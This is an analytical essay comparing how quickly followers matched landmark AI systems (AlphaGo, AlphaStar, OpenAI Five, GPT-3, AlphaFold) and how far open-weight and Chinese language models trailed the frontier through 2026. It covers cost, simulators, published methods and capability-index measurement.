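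### What rivals took from DeepMind's papers

Companies other than Tencent also learned from the January 2016 AlphaGo paper. Liu Yongsheng told Synced that two older programs, Japan's DeepZenGo and France's Crazy Stone, had added neural networks within the previous year and become much stronger.

The AlphaGo Zero paper probably helped rivals too, as Hassabis had expected. Axios' 2018 article *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* reports that after Fine Art beat Ke Jie in a two-stone handicap game, Tencent conceded that DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero had inspired the program. Axios used this to argue that China was following the United States and might never fully catch up. The experts it interviewed thought American and Canadian researchers were freer to abandon an approach and start again, which would leave everyone else a step behind.

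Tencent was clearly following, but its program Fine Art got its two-stone win very soon after the AlphaGo Zero paper, so the win is weak evidence that followers stay far behind.

That paper can't explain the whole of Go's spread, because Fine Art and DeepZenGo had reached roughly top professional strength before it appeared. Rivals also built their programs without AlphaGo's code or trained networks. Tencent had help from strong players, which no paper could provide. It hired the 9-dan professional Luo Xihe as a training partner, and others on its own Go site showed the team where the program went wrong.

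### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. On 19 December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind announced the result and outlined the method on 24 January 2019 (*AlphaStar*, 2019). DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, had already released tools for connecting AI programs to the game and a large collection of games played by people.

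Ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft II because, as in rock-paper-scissors, no strategy beats all the others. A program that learns only to beat its latest version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs. The main agent learned to beat every program in the league, including older versions. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for strategies that beat the main agent, which then had to learn a defence. All of them started by imitating human games, because a program that began with random play would almost never stumble on a winning strategy.

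DeepMind published a second post with the same short title, *AlphaStar* (2019), alongside the full paper on 30 October. By then AlphaStar could play all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This record was weaker than AlphaGo's, and MaNa could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

SCC, made by the Beijing company inspir.ai, was the first follower to beat top professionals. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) report in *SCC* that it beat two professional champions 2–0 each on 21 June 2020, 18 months after AlphaStar beat MaNa. The team started around the time of DeepMind's first announcement, without the full details, and used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing. The team later adopted an idea from DeepMind's full paper and rewarded the program for following building plans from human games. SCC trained for only one race on one map, so it was closer to AlphaStar's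 first version than to its second.

Tencent's attempt to copy AlphaStar shows how much harder copying gets on a small budget. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaStar's training used 3,072 TPU cores for 44 days. At two cores per chip and \$2 per chip-hour, that comes to about \$3.2 million, close to the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's longest run. Another 50,400 processor cores ran the game itself, an expense Go programs hardly have.

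Tencent had 144 GPUs. It first reproduced AlphaStar's league as closely as it could, but its system generated games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two simple early attacks because the exploiters found too few other strategies for it to learn from. Tencent fixed this by training some exploiters on human games featuring particular units and writing rules about which units beat which. After 57 days, at a cost of about \$390,000 at the same hourly rate, Tencent's agent, TStarBot-X, won 11 of 12 games against two players in the top league.

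Tencent released the code and trained network in November 2020. SCC's developers rated the program lower, at about the level of two players from the league below who did not specialise in its race.

In Go, Leela Zero's volunteers could follow DeepMind's method with much less computing power by taking longer. The StarCraft II method stopped working when Tencent scaled it down, even though Tencent had the paper, the simulator and the human games. A published method therefore helps a follower less if it works only at the leader's scale.

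StarCraft II programs also never gained as large a lead over humans as Go programs have. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later Tencent program that used far less computing than AlphaStar and won 35 of 65 games against four professionals. Facebook's Go program had won all 20 of its games against professionals. A later StarCraft II program could therefore match AlphaStar without being superhuman by the standards of Go.

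Dota 2, in which two teams of five players control heroes with different powers, was harder still to simulate. OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a game involves about 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning alone gives very little guidance. OpenAI team members who knew the game chose additional rewards for things like collecting resources. Valve, which owns the game, also kept changing it, and OpenAI had to modify its partly trained network more than twenty times to cope with these updates and its own changes.

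Training took about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, nearly the same as the rough estimate for ELF OpenGo, but the project was much bigger. OpenAI used 1,536 GPUs at the peak for the learning step alone. Running that many for all 180 days of training would cost \$13 million at \$2 per GPU-hour, though OpenAI used fewer for much of the time. OpenAI also used up to 172,800 processor cores, mostly to play the games.

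The closest follower of OpenAI's Dota 2 program was built for a different game, Tencent's mobile game Honor of Kings. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Tencent's program won 40 of 42 matches against professionals. The paper appeared in November 2020, 19 months after OpenAI's win. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes Honor of Kings as simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map, fewer skills per hero and shorter games.

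In one respect Tencent went further. OpenAI Five could play only 17 heroes, and an attempt to expand to 25 made training unacceptably slow. With $n$ heroes, the number of ways to choose two teams of five is

$$\binom{n}{10} \times \binom{10}{5}$$

which is 4.9 million for 17 heroes and 214 billion for 40. Tencent handled 40 by training separate programs on fixed teams, distilling them into one network, and only then mixing the teams. Tencent had good reason to make this effort, since it sells games and could use its own players' records to choose balanced teams.

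### GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The paper described the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI did not release the trained model. Other companies could buy access from OpenAI or build their own model.

Ben Cottier, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, studied how long it took other developers to match or reproduce GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. The first successful open reproduction of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, after 23 months. Researchers had to apply for OPT's parameters, and Cottier later added a note that it was probably much less capable than GPT-3 overall.

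*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) concludes that getting access to enough computing was the main obstacle to diffusion. In the same series, Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final run cost \$12 million and that all the computing for the project, including experiments, cost \$49 million. OPT's final run cost \$1.7 million, mainly because Meta used newer chips.

Cottier estimates that publishing more details would have made a fairly small difference. Knowing GPT-3's training settings saved a follower about 8% of its computing. Having the training code would have saved Meta about two weeks, and EleutherAI, an independent research collective with fewer experienced staff, about two months. These are one researcher's educated guesses, but secrecy about code could explain a 23-month lag only if they were badly wrong.

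EleutherAI's largest model in its attempt to copy GPT-3 used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and was much weaker. Facebook also used far less compute than AlphaGo Zero's largest run, which took roughly as much arithmetic as GPT-3, but ELF OpenGo was still good enough to beat any human. Followers in Go could save money by copying a smaller version because it would still be superhuman, whereas a smaller GPT-3 was a worse language model.

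Cost doesn't explain everything, though. Meta, then called Facebook, reproduced AlphaGo Zero's method within seven months of publication, at a cost of about \$1.3 million, not much less than OPT's final run. Meta's training log for OPT covers only about 11 weeks, so much of the 23 months may have passed before the company made a serious attempt, and waiting also made that attempt cheaper.

Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3's success sped up language-model work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. The range is wide partly because it is hard to separate the paper's effect from the effects of the excitement around it and of what researchers had heard privately.

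### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which affects what it does in the body. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in which programs predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Unlike a Go program, a program that predicts protein shapes can't generate new correct answers to practise on. But scientists had spent decades adding measured structures to a public database, and a developer can score a prediction exactly by comparing it with the measured structure of the same protein.

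For months, outsiders had little more than DeepMind's general description of the program. They knew that it compared related proteins and used attention, which lets a network weigh how much each part of its input matters to the others, but they did not know the exact design or training method. Minkyung Baek and colleagues in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold from this rough description, according to Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers*. Epoch AI puts the lag at seven months.

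RoseTTAFold was close to AlphaFold 2 but clearly worse. On a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, it scored about 80% on the CASP14 proteins, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Training took four weeks on 64 GPUs, which would cost \$86,000 at \$2 per GPU-hour. RoseTTAFold was only briefly the one strong program that others could use, because its paper came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's, and DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code too.

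This release did not include everything needed to retrain the system, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. The OpenFold project rebuilt the missing parts. In *OpenProteinSet*, its copy scored 73.8 on 90 test structures from the next contest, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, a difference well within the margin of error. But to save computing, the project generated some of the training data with AlphaFold 2's parameters, so OpenFold's accuracy came partly from distillation.

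DeepMind was more secretive with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. When Nature published the paper in May 2024, DeepMind offered a website for non-commercial use but no code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. Nature's editor, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts pseudocode (a program's steps written out for human readers) instead of code (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). DeepMind later released the code for non-commercial use, but gave the trained parameters only to academics who asked for them (Human Progress, *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*).

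Other developers released HelixFold3 in August, three months after the paper, and Chai-1 in the autumn. In November, a team led by two MIT graduate students released Boltz-1, with code and parameters that anyone could use commercially. Galusha, in *MIT Researchers Release Boltz-1, an Open-Source Alternative to AlphaFold 3*, reports that it promised to perform as well as AlphaFold 3.

The two AlphaFold cases suggest that a full description helps followers get the details right more than it helps them start quickly. Academics came close to AlphaFold 2 in seven months with only an outline, and they seem to have matched AlphaFold 3 in six months with a detailed paper but no code. But Boltz-1's developers also had AlphaFold 2's code and several years of related work, so the better result can't all be due to the paper.

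Drug companies gave teams a reason to copy AlphaFold and some of the money to do it. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, the companies backed OpenFold because they did not want to depend on Google. Nobody had a similar reason to fund a free StarCraft II program.

### Which features go with a short lag

The table compares these cases with Go. Each lag runs from the original's public success or publication, except AlphaStar's, which runs from the match against MaNa. Chip costs again assume \$2 an hour.

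| Original and follower | Published method | Simulator | Exact reward | Cost | Commercial demand | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo; ELF OpenGo | Yes, in stages | Yes, almost free to run | Yes | \$1.3 million for the follower | Low | 26 months; under 7 from the AlphaGo Zero paper |
| AlphaStar; SCC | Outline, then full paper | Yes, but slow | Yes, with added rewards | \$3.2 million for the original; about a tenth for SCC | Low | 18 months, for one race and map |
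| OpenAI Five; Tencent's Honor of Kings program | Yes, after eight months | Yes, but slow and changing | Yes, with added rewards | Up to \$13 million for the original's learning step | High for a games company | 19 months, in a simpler game |
| GPT-3; Gopher, then OPT-175B | Yes, without code | No | Only for predicting text | \$12 million for the original; \$1.7 million for OPT | High | 7 months for DeepMind; 23 for a weaker open copy |
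| AlphaFold 2; RoseTTAFold | Outline only | No, but a public database | Yes | \$86,000 for the follower | High | 7 months, with lower accuracy |
| AlphaFold 3; Boltz-1 | Yes, without code | No, but a public database | Yes | Within reach of a university group | High | 6 months |

The clearest result is that followers don't need the leader's code. In Go, with GPT-3 and in both AlphaFold cases, they needed at most a good description. DeepSeek had less than that to work from, because OpenAI kept o1's method mostly to itself, but it still matched o1 within about four months.

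Simulators seem to matter less than the contrast between Go and language models suggests. The fastest open copies in the table are of AlphaFold 2 and 3, which have no simulator. The two video-game systems have simulators, but followers took a year and a half to produce narrower or simpler versions of them. Structural biologists already had the readily available data and reliable test that a simulator provides. Systems in fields with a large public collection of correct answers may spread as quickly as Go programs did, or faster.

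High cost mainly delays followers who can't pay. DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 in seven months, about as long as academics needed to get close to AlphaFold 2, but the public waited more than three times as long for an open copy of GPT-3. This fits the view that frontier capabilities reach a few rich companies first and everyone else later better than it fits the idea that expensive systems are harder to copy in general.

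These conclusions are tentative because the features tend to occur together. The AlphaFold systems were cheap to copy, in demand and easy to test, so any of these could explain why followers were quick. Even if we reduce the table's first five features to yes or no, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. The table fits the view that commercial demand explains everything almost as well as the view that cost does.

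The lags also rest on different standards for what counts as a copy. If a copy had to equal the original, RoseTTAFold's seven-month lag behind AlphaFold 2 would not count, and OPT might not count as a copy of GPT-3. If we accepted approximate copies everywhere, Go's lag would fall to the eight months that Fine Art took.

### The systems that are easy to forget

A bigger problem with arguing from cases like these is that people remember AlphaGo and AlphaFold partly because so many others built on them, while a system that nobody copied may be forgotten.

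Suppose leading laboratories build ten impressive systems, and rivals copy five within a year and never copy the rest. If we look only at the copied systems, we would expect every new system to be copied within a year, when the true chance was one in two. Adding more famous copies to the table would make that conclusion look better supported without correcting the error.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five reduce the bias a little, because they became famous for their own results rather than for what followed. But a missing or partial copy is hard to interpret. If no one repeated OpenAI's result in Dota 2, it could have been too difficult, or nobody may have wanted to spend millions of dollars on a game after OpenAI had shown it could be done. The first explanation would matter a great deal to a language-model company and the second very little, because customers' spending would give its rivals a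 reason to copy whatever they lacked.

Secrecy creates the opposite error, because it can make the lag look longer than it was. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish it until December 2021. For a year, an outsider would have thought DeepMind had nothing better than GPT-3. Other companies may have matched a leader and never announced it.

A fairer test would choose the systems before looking at what happened to them. For example, one could list every model that set a new record during a given period, then note when each follower matched it, including in the count any records that were never matched. This is much easier for language models than for the systems in the table, because many developers release new models every few months and outside organisations run the same tests on all of them.

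## How far open-weight and Chinese language models have trailed, compared with Go

By Raschka's count, the best open-weight language model was 93 days behind the best commercially available one on 3 December 2026. Other measurements from the same year put open-weight models four, seven or ten months behind. These figures can all be right because they come from different tests and measure the lag from different starting points. To compare any of them with the Go record, we need to measure both by the same rule.

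### How test scores become a lag

No single test covers the whole period since 2023. GPT-4 would have scored almost nothing on a test hard enough to separate the models of 2026, and nearly every current model gets full marks on the tests that challenged GPT-4. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines 41 tests into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method draws on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

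The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and tests on the same scale. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ controls how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 155, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 for both. A model with a capability of 140 should get 88% on the easy test and 5% on the hard one. A model at 150 should get 98% and 27%. A computer works backwards from thousands of real scores to the capabilities and difficulties that fit them best. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may never have taken the same test, but the index can still compare them through models that took both the old tests and the new ones.

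ECI units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and that the fit determines the other models' scores.

To read a lag from an index, we take the follower's score $s$ and look for the first day on which some leading model had scored at least as much. If $F(t')$ is the best leading score at time $t'$, the lag at time $t$ is

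$$t - \min\{t' : F(t') \ge s\}$$

Raschka applies this rule to a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the intervening 29 days. Measured this way, the lag grows by one day each day until a follower releases a stronger model, and then it drops.

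The rule can also be very sensitive to small differences in score, because the frontier moves in jumps. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.1 has 149.94 points and GPT-5 has 150.00. GPT-5 came out 243 days before GLM-5.1, so the lag is eight months. With a tenth of a point more, GLM-5.1 would have passed GPT-5 and been compared with a later release such as Gemini 3 Pro, which came out only 140 days before it. A tenth of a point is far smaller than Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1, which runs from 147.6 to 157.1. Averages over several models are therefore more reliable than any single lag.

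### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 has 126.0 points in Epoch AI's May 2026 scores. The first other company to match it may well have been Anthropic, also American, which released Claude 3 Opus nearly a year later, on 4 March 2024. Claude 3 Opus has 126.8 points in Epoch's October 2025 scores.

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, came within about half a point of GPT-4 in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4's release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, clearly passed GPT-4 in July 2024 with 128.1 points, so the open-weight lag was at most 16 months. The Chinese lag was about 15 months if Qwen2-72B's score counts as matching GPT-4. If it doesn't, the lag was at most 21 months, because DeepSeek-V3 had 132.3 points when it came out in December 2024.

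Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released it in mid-2024, according to Raschka. Much of the reason the lag was so short is that the frontier had barely moved in the 16 months since GPT-4. GPT-4o, released 71 days before Llama, was only two or three points better than the original GPT-4.

Frontier progress then sped up with the reasoning models, and the followers stayed close behind. In Epoch's scores, o1-preview had reached DeepSeek-V3's level 105 days before V3 came out. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, which is the time between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and R1's release.

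### Three months, then four

In October 2025, Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months. Its average for January to May 2026 was four months. The table gives each model's lag on the day its weights came out. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 follow from Epoch's scores, and the others are Raschka's.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Weights released | Lag at release |
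|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 105 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 173 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lags rise until early 2026 and then fall for the Chinese models, and the two indexes use different tests, so it is hard to argue from these numbers that open-weight models are catching up or falling further behind. The lag stayed between about two and six months while the frontier advanced a long way.

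### Why eight points is not four months

Epoch also gave its 2026 gap as an average of 8 points, and compared this with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out eight and a half months apart. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch's later estimate, and at that rate 8 points takes

$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

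So the same analysis gives a lag of four months if we read it in time and about seven if we convert the points.

Part of the difference arises because the frontier advances in jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 points, on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level by 1.9 points five months earlier, on 18 November, so the gap started at 1.9 points rather than zero. By 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the frontier had risen another 5.9 points, leaving Kimi 7.8 points behind. At 14 points a year, that gap equals 6.6 months of progress, although only 5.1 months had passed since Gemini 3 Pro. The rest of the difference comes from averaging, since the average lag and the average point gap don't have to describe the same typical model.

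The size of a point also changes when Epoch adds tests and refits the index. In October 2025, GPT-5 was about 6 points ahead of o3, OpenAI's second main reasoning model. In May 2026, the two models were 2.7 points apart. The 7-point gap that Epoch reported in 2025 and the 8-point gap of 2026 are therefore in different units, so we can't conclude that the gap grew by a point.

Measuring the lag in months has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every gap near the top of the scale would leave the models in the same order and every lag unchanged. A new fit affects the lag only if it changes which model ranks higher. This happened with DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, which was below OpenAI's o3-mini in the first set of scores and above it in the second.

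Percentage gaps are a worse measure than point gaps because they depend on where the scale starts. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind their American rivals in October, the smallest gap on record, but a percentage like this doesn't measure how long anyone has to wait. On Epoch's scale, which sets GPT-5 at 150, an 8-point gap below a score of 158 is 5%. If Epoch had set GPT-5 at 50 and kept the points the same size, the same gap would be 14%.

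### Private tests and longer tasks

Open-weight models lag further behind on tests whose questions are secret. In 2026, they were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones.

These figures come from a slightly different rule, which measures the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold, such as 40% or 45% of the questions, to when an open-weight model passes it. This tends to give longer lags. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored between o3 and GPT-5 on Epoch's index, so its lag can reasonably be measured from either model. Raschka's rule would count the 173 days since GPT-5, which had already passed Kimi's level, while a threshold at o3's score would count the 286 days since o3, which Kimi had just overtaken.

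The choice of rule can't explain why the lag is so much longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, though, because the rule was the same for both. Some developers may have trained on the public questions or very similar ones. If so, an index built largely from public tests makes followers look a few months closer to the leaders than they are. The lag in real work could be longer still, because private benchmarks also favour tasks with checkable answers, and the leaders have more paying customers to learn from.

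The private tests may instead overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through another company rather than the developer's own website, and some of these hosts run models badly. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which may have raised its scores. On both public and private tests, the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since. Leaked questions and bad hosting do not explain a trend that appears on both as easily.

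Computer security is a useful check because several organisations measure it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. It performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short, narrow tasks, and like Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. So the lag was four months on the short tasks and seven on the long ones, as we would expect if small error rates add up over many steps. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in earlier internal tests, so by its measure the lag had shrunk.

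The American government's counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A model half a year behind can still be strong enough to do damage. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly \$1,000 each.

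Epoch found a similar lag in a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on its test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

### What KataGo's rating missed

Equal scores may not mean equal ability, as an example from Go shows. KataGo is far stronger than the best humans by any ordinary measure, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to exploit its mistakes. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

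The attacker's best-known trick is to let KataGo build a group of stones that closes into a ring, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save, and loses a huge number of stones at once. Human players learned to do this without a computer's help, and the trick also worked against other superhuman programs. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not find out whether it had the same weakness.

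Winning 97% of games corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. A rating based only on those games would put the attacker far above KataGo, although it would lose to many players whom KataGo beats easily. A single number can't describe three players who each beat one of the others. A capability index also reduces performance to one number, so two language models can have equal scores while one of them fails badly on some kind of task the benchmarks omit. Such gaps seem more likely in models from followers who choose their training tasks with the benchmarks in mind.

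In 2026, the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in a game where he received a two-stone handicap. KataGo is still superhuman in an even game, but the program Fine Art had won 30 of 34 games against professionals at the same handicap in January 2018. Shin's result suggests that the best humans, who have now trained with these programs for years, are not as far behind as the Elo ratings imply.

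### The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag

Since early 2025 the leading open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so people often use one lag as shorthand for the other. The two lags differed in July 2024, when the best open-weight model was Meta's and Chinese developers were further behind. They would differ again if Chinese companies withheld the weights of their best models, but there is little sign of that so far. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights, but Epoch scored it about a point below an open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba had released two months earlier.

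Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, the open-weight lag would rise to about six months, excluding the models they had already released, but the Chinese lag would not change.

In late November 2026, several news outlets reported that Chinese models could fall nine months behind (e.g. Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*). The figure comes from an internal estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). They thought their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to American models' outputs. The nine-month figure is a forecast that depends on that loss of access, and nobody had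 measured a lag that long. The researchers should know better than most how much they depend on those outputs, but the estimate reached the public second-hand.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large clusters of advanced American chips abroad, which could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.4 in the meantime.

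Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses its overseas computing. Longer intervals would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot were the only follower and each of its models came out 64 days behind the frontier, the lag would grow to about 245 days over the six months before the next release, for an average of five months. With a year between releases, the average would be eight months. Other companies release models between Moonshot's, so the real effect would be smaller unless the restrictions slowed all the companies together, as intended.

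### Models that outsiders could not use

All these lags start when a model goes on sale, or at least when outsiders can test it. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI's staff had used GPT-4 for about eight months before its release. If we count from the start of that internal use, open-weight models trailed GPT-4 by about two years.

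Part of the delay with o3 is publicly documented. OpenAI announced an early version on 20 December 2024 and released the model on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5 had passed o3 on Epoch's index by January 2026. The lag is a little over nine months from the release and 13 months from the announcement.

The measured frontier leaves out some systems, however good they are. For example, Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, announced in May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score.

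Followers also hold models back before release, so the measured lag is wrong only by the difference between their delay and the leaders'. If a leader and a follower each test a new model for two months before release, the lag between their private models is the same as the lag between their public ones. Leaders probably wait longer on average, since they have more to lose from a bad release and less pressure to prove they have caught up. If so, the true lag is longer than the measured one by an amount outsiders can't know.

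### Would a forecast from Go have been right?

For Go, Raschka's rule gives a shorter lag than the 26 months between the Lee Sedol match and ELF OpenGo, because ELF OpenGo was much stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. The first DeepMind program as strong as ELF OpenGo was probably AlphaGo Master, so Kimi's 64 days should be compared with the 16 months between Master's winning streak and Facebook's release of ELF OpenGo. The 26 months should be compared with the time it took an open-weight model to pass a particular milestone, such as GPT-4.

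| What happened | Go | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company matched the milestone | 8 to 12 months (Fine Art) | About 12 months for GPT-4 (Claude 3 Opus); 4 for o1 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| A Chinese company matched it | 8 to 12 months (Fine Art) | 15 to 21 months at most for GPT-4; 4 for o1 |
| Anyone could download a system past the milestone | 26 months (ELF OpenGo) | At most 16 months for GPT-4; 4 for o1; about 9 for o3 |
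| Lag of the downloadable system on its release day | 16 months (ELF OpenGo) | 2 to 6 months, 2024 to 2026 |
| A system that good ran on a home computer | 26 months | Within a year, by Epoch's August 2025 estimate |

Someone forecasting from Go in March 2023 would have expected a rival to match GPT-4 in about a year and the public to have a model that good in about two. The estimate for a rival was almost exactly right. The estimate for the public was too long by at least eight months, and by well over a year for the reasoning models.

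The choice of measure hardly changes this. The longest open-weight lag measured in 2026 was ten months, on private benchmarks. Adding the eight months for which OpenAI kept GPT-4 to itself brings the total to 18 months, compared with 26 in Go. The Go figure excludes any time DeepMind had AlphaGo before the match, so this comparison favours the Go forecast. A follower with hidden weaknesses like KataGo's might not count as having caught up, but the Go programs had those weaknesses too.

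The forecast from Go would also have given the wrong reasons for a quick spread. Go suggests that followers need a published method, cheap training and an exact score. Language-model followers had less of all three and still caught up faster. One reason is that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were already training large models of their own. Followers could also study and imitate a product on sale, whereas nobody could buy access to AlphaGo. Several of them released their weights, which Tencent had not done in Go, and this accounts for most of the difference in how long the public waited for access.

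Any of those advantages could end. The companies could stop releasing weights, and the American restrictions are meant to remove the other two. A forecaster who knew only that language models had spread faster than Go programs could not tell how much their spread would slow if these advantages ended.

If language models followed KataGo's timeline of three to five years, a small team could train its own equivalent of GPT-4 between March 2026 and March 2028. That is probably too early, given how fast training costs have been falling. The public got the finished models sooner than Go would suggest, but the ability to make them is probably spreading more slowly than it did in Go.
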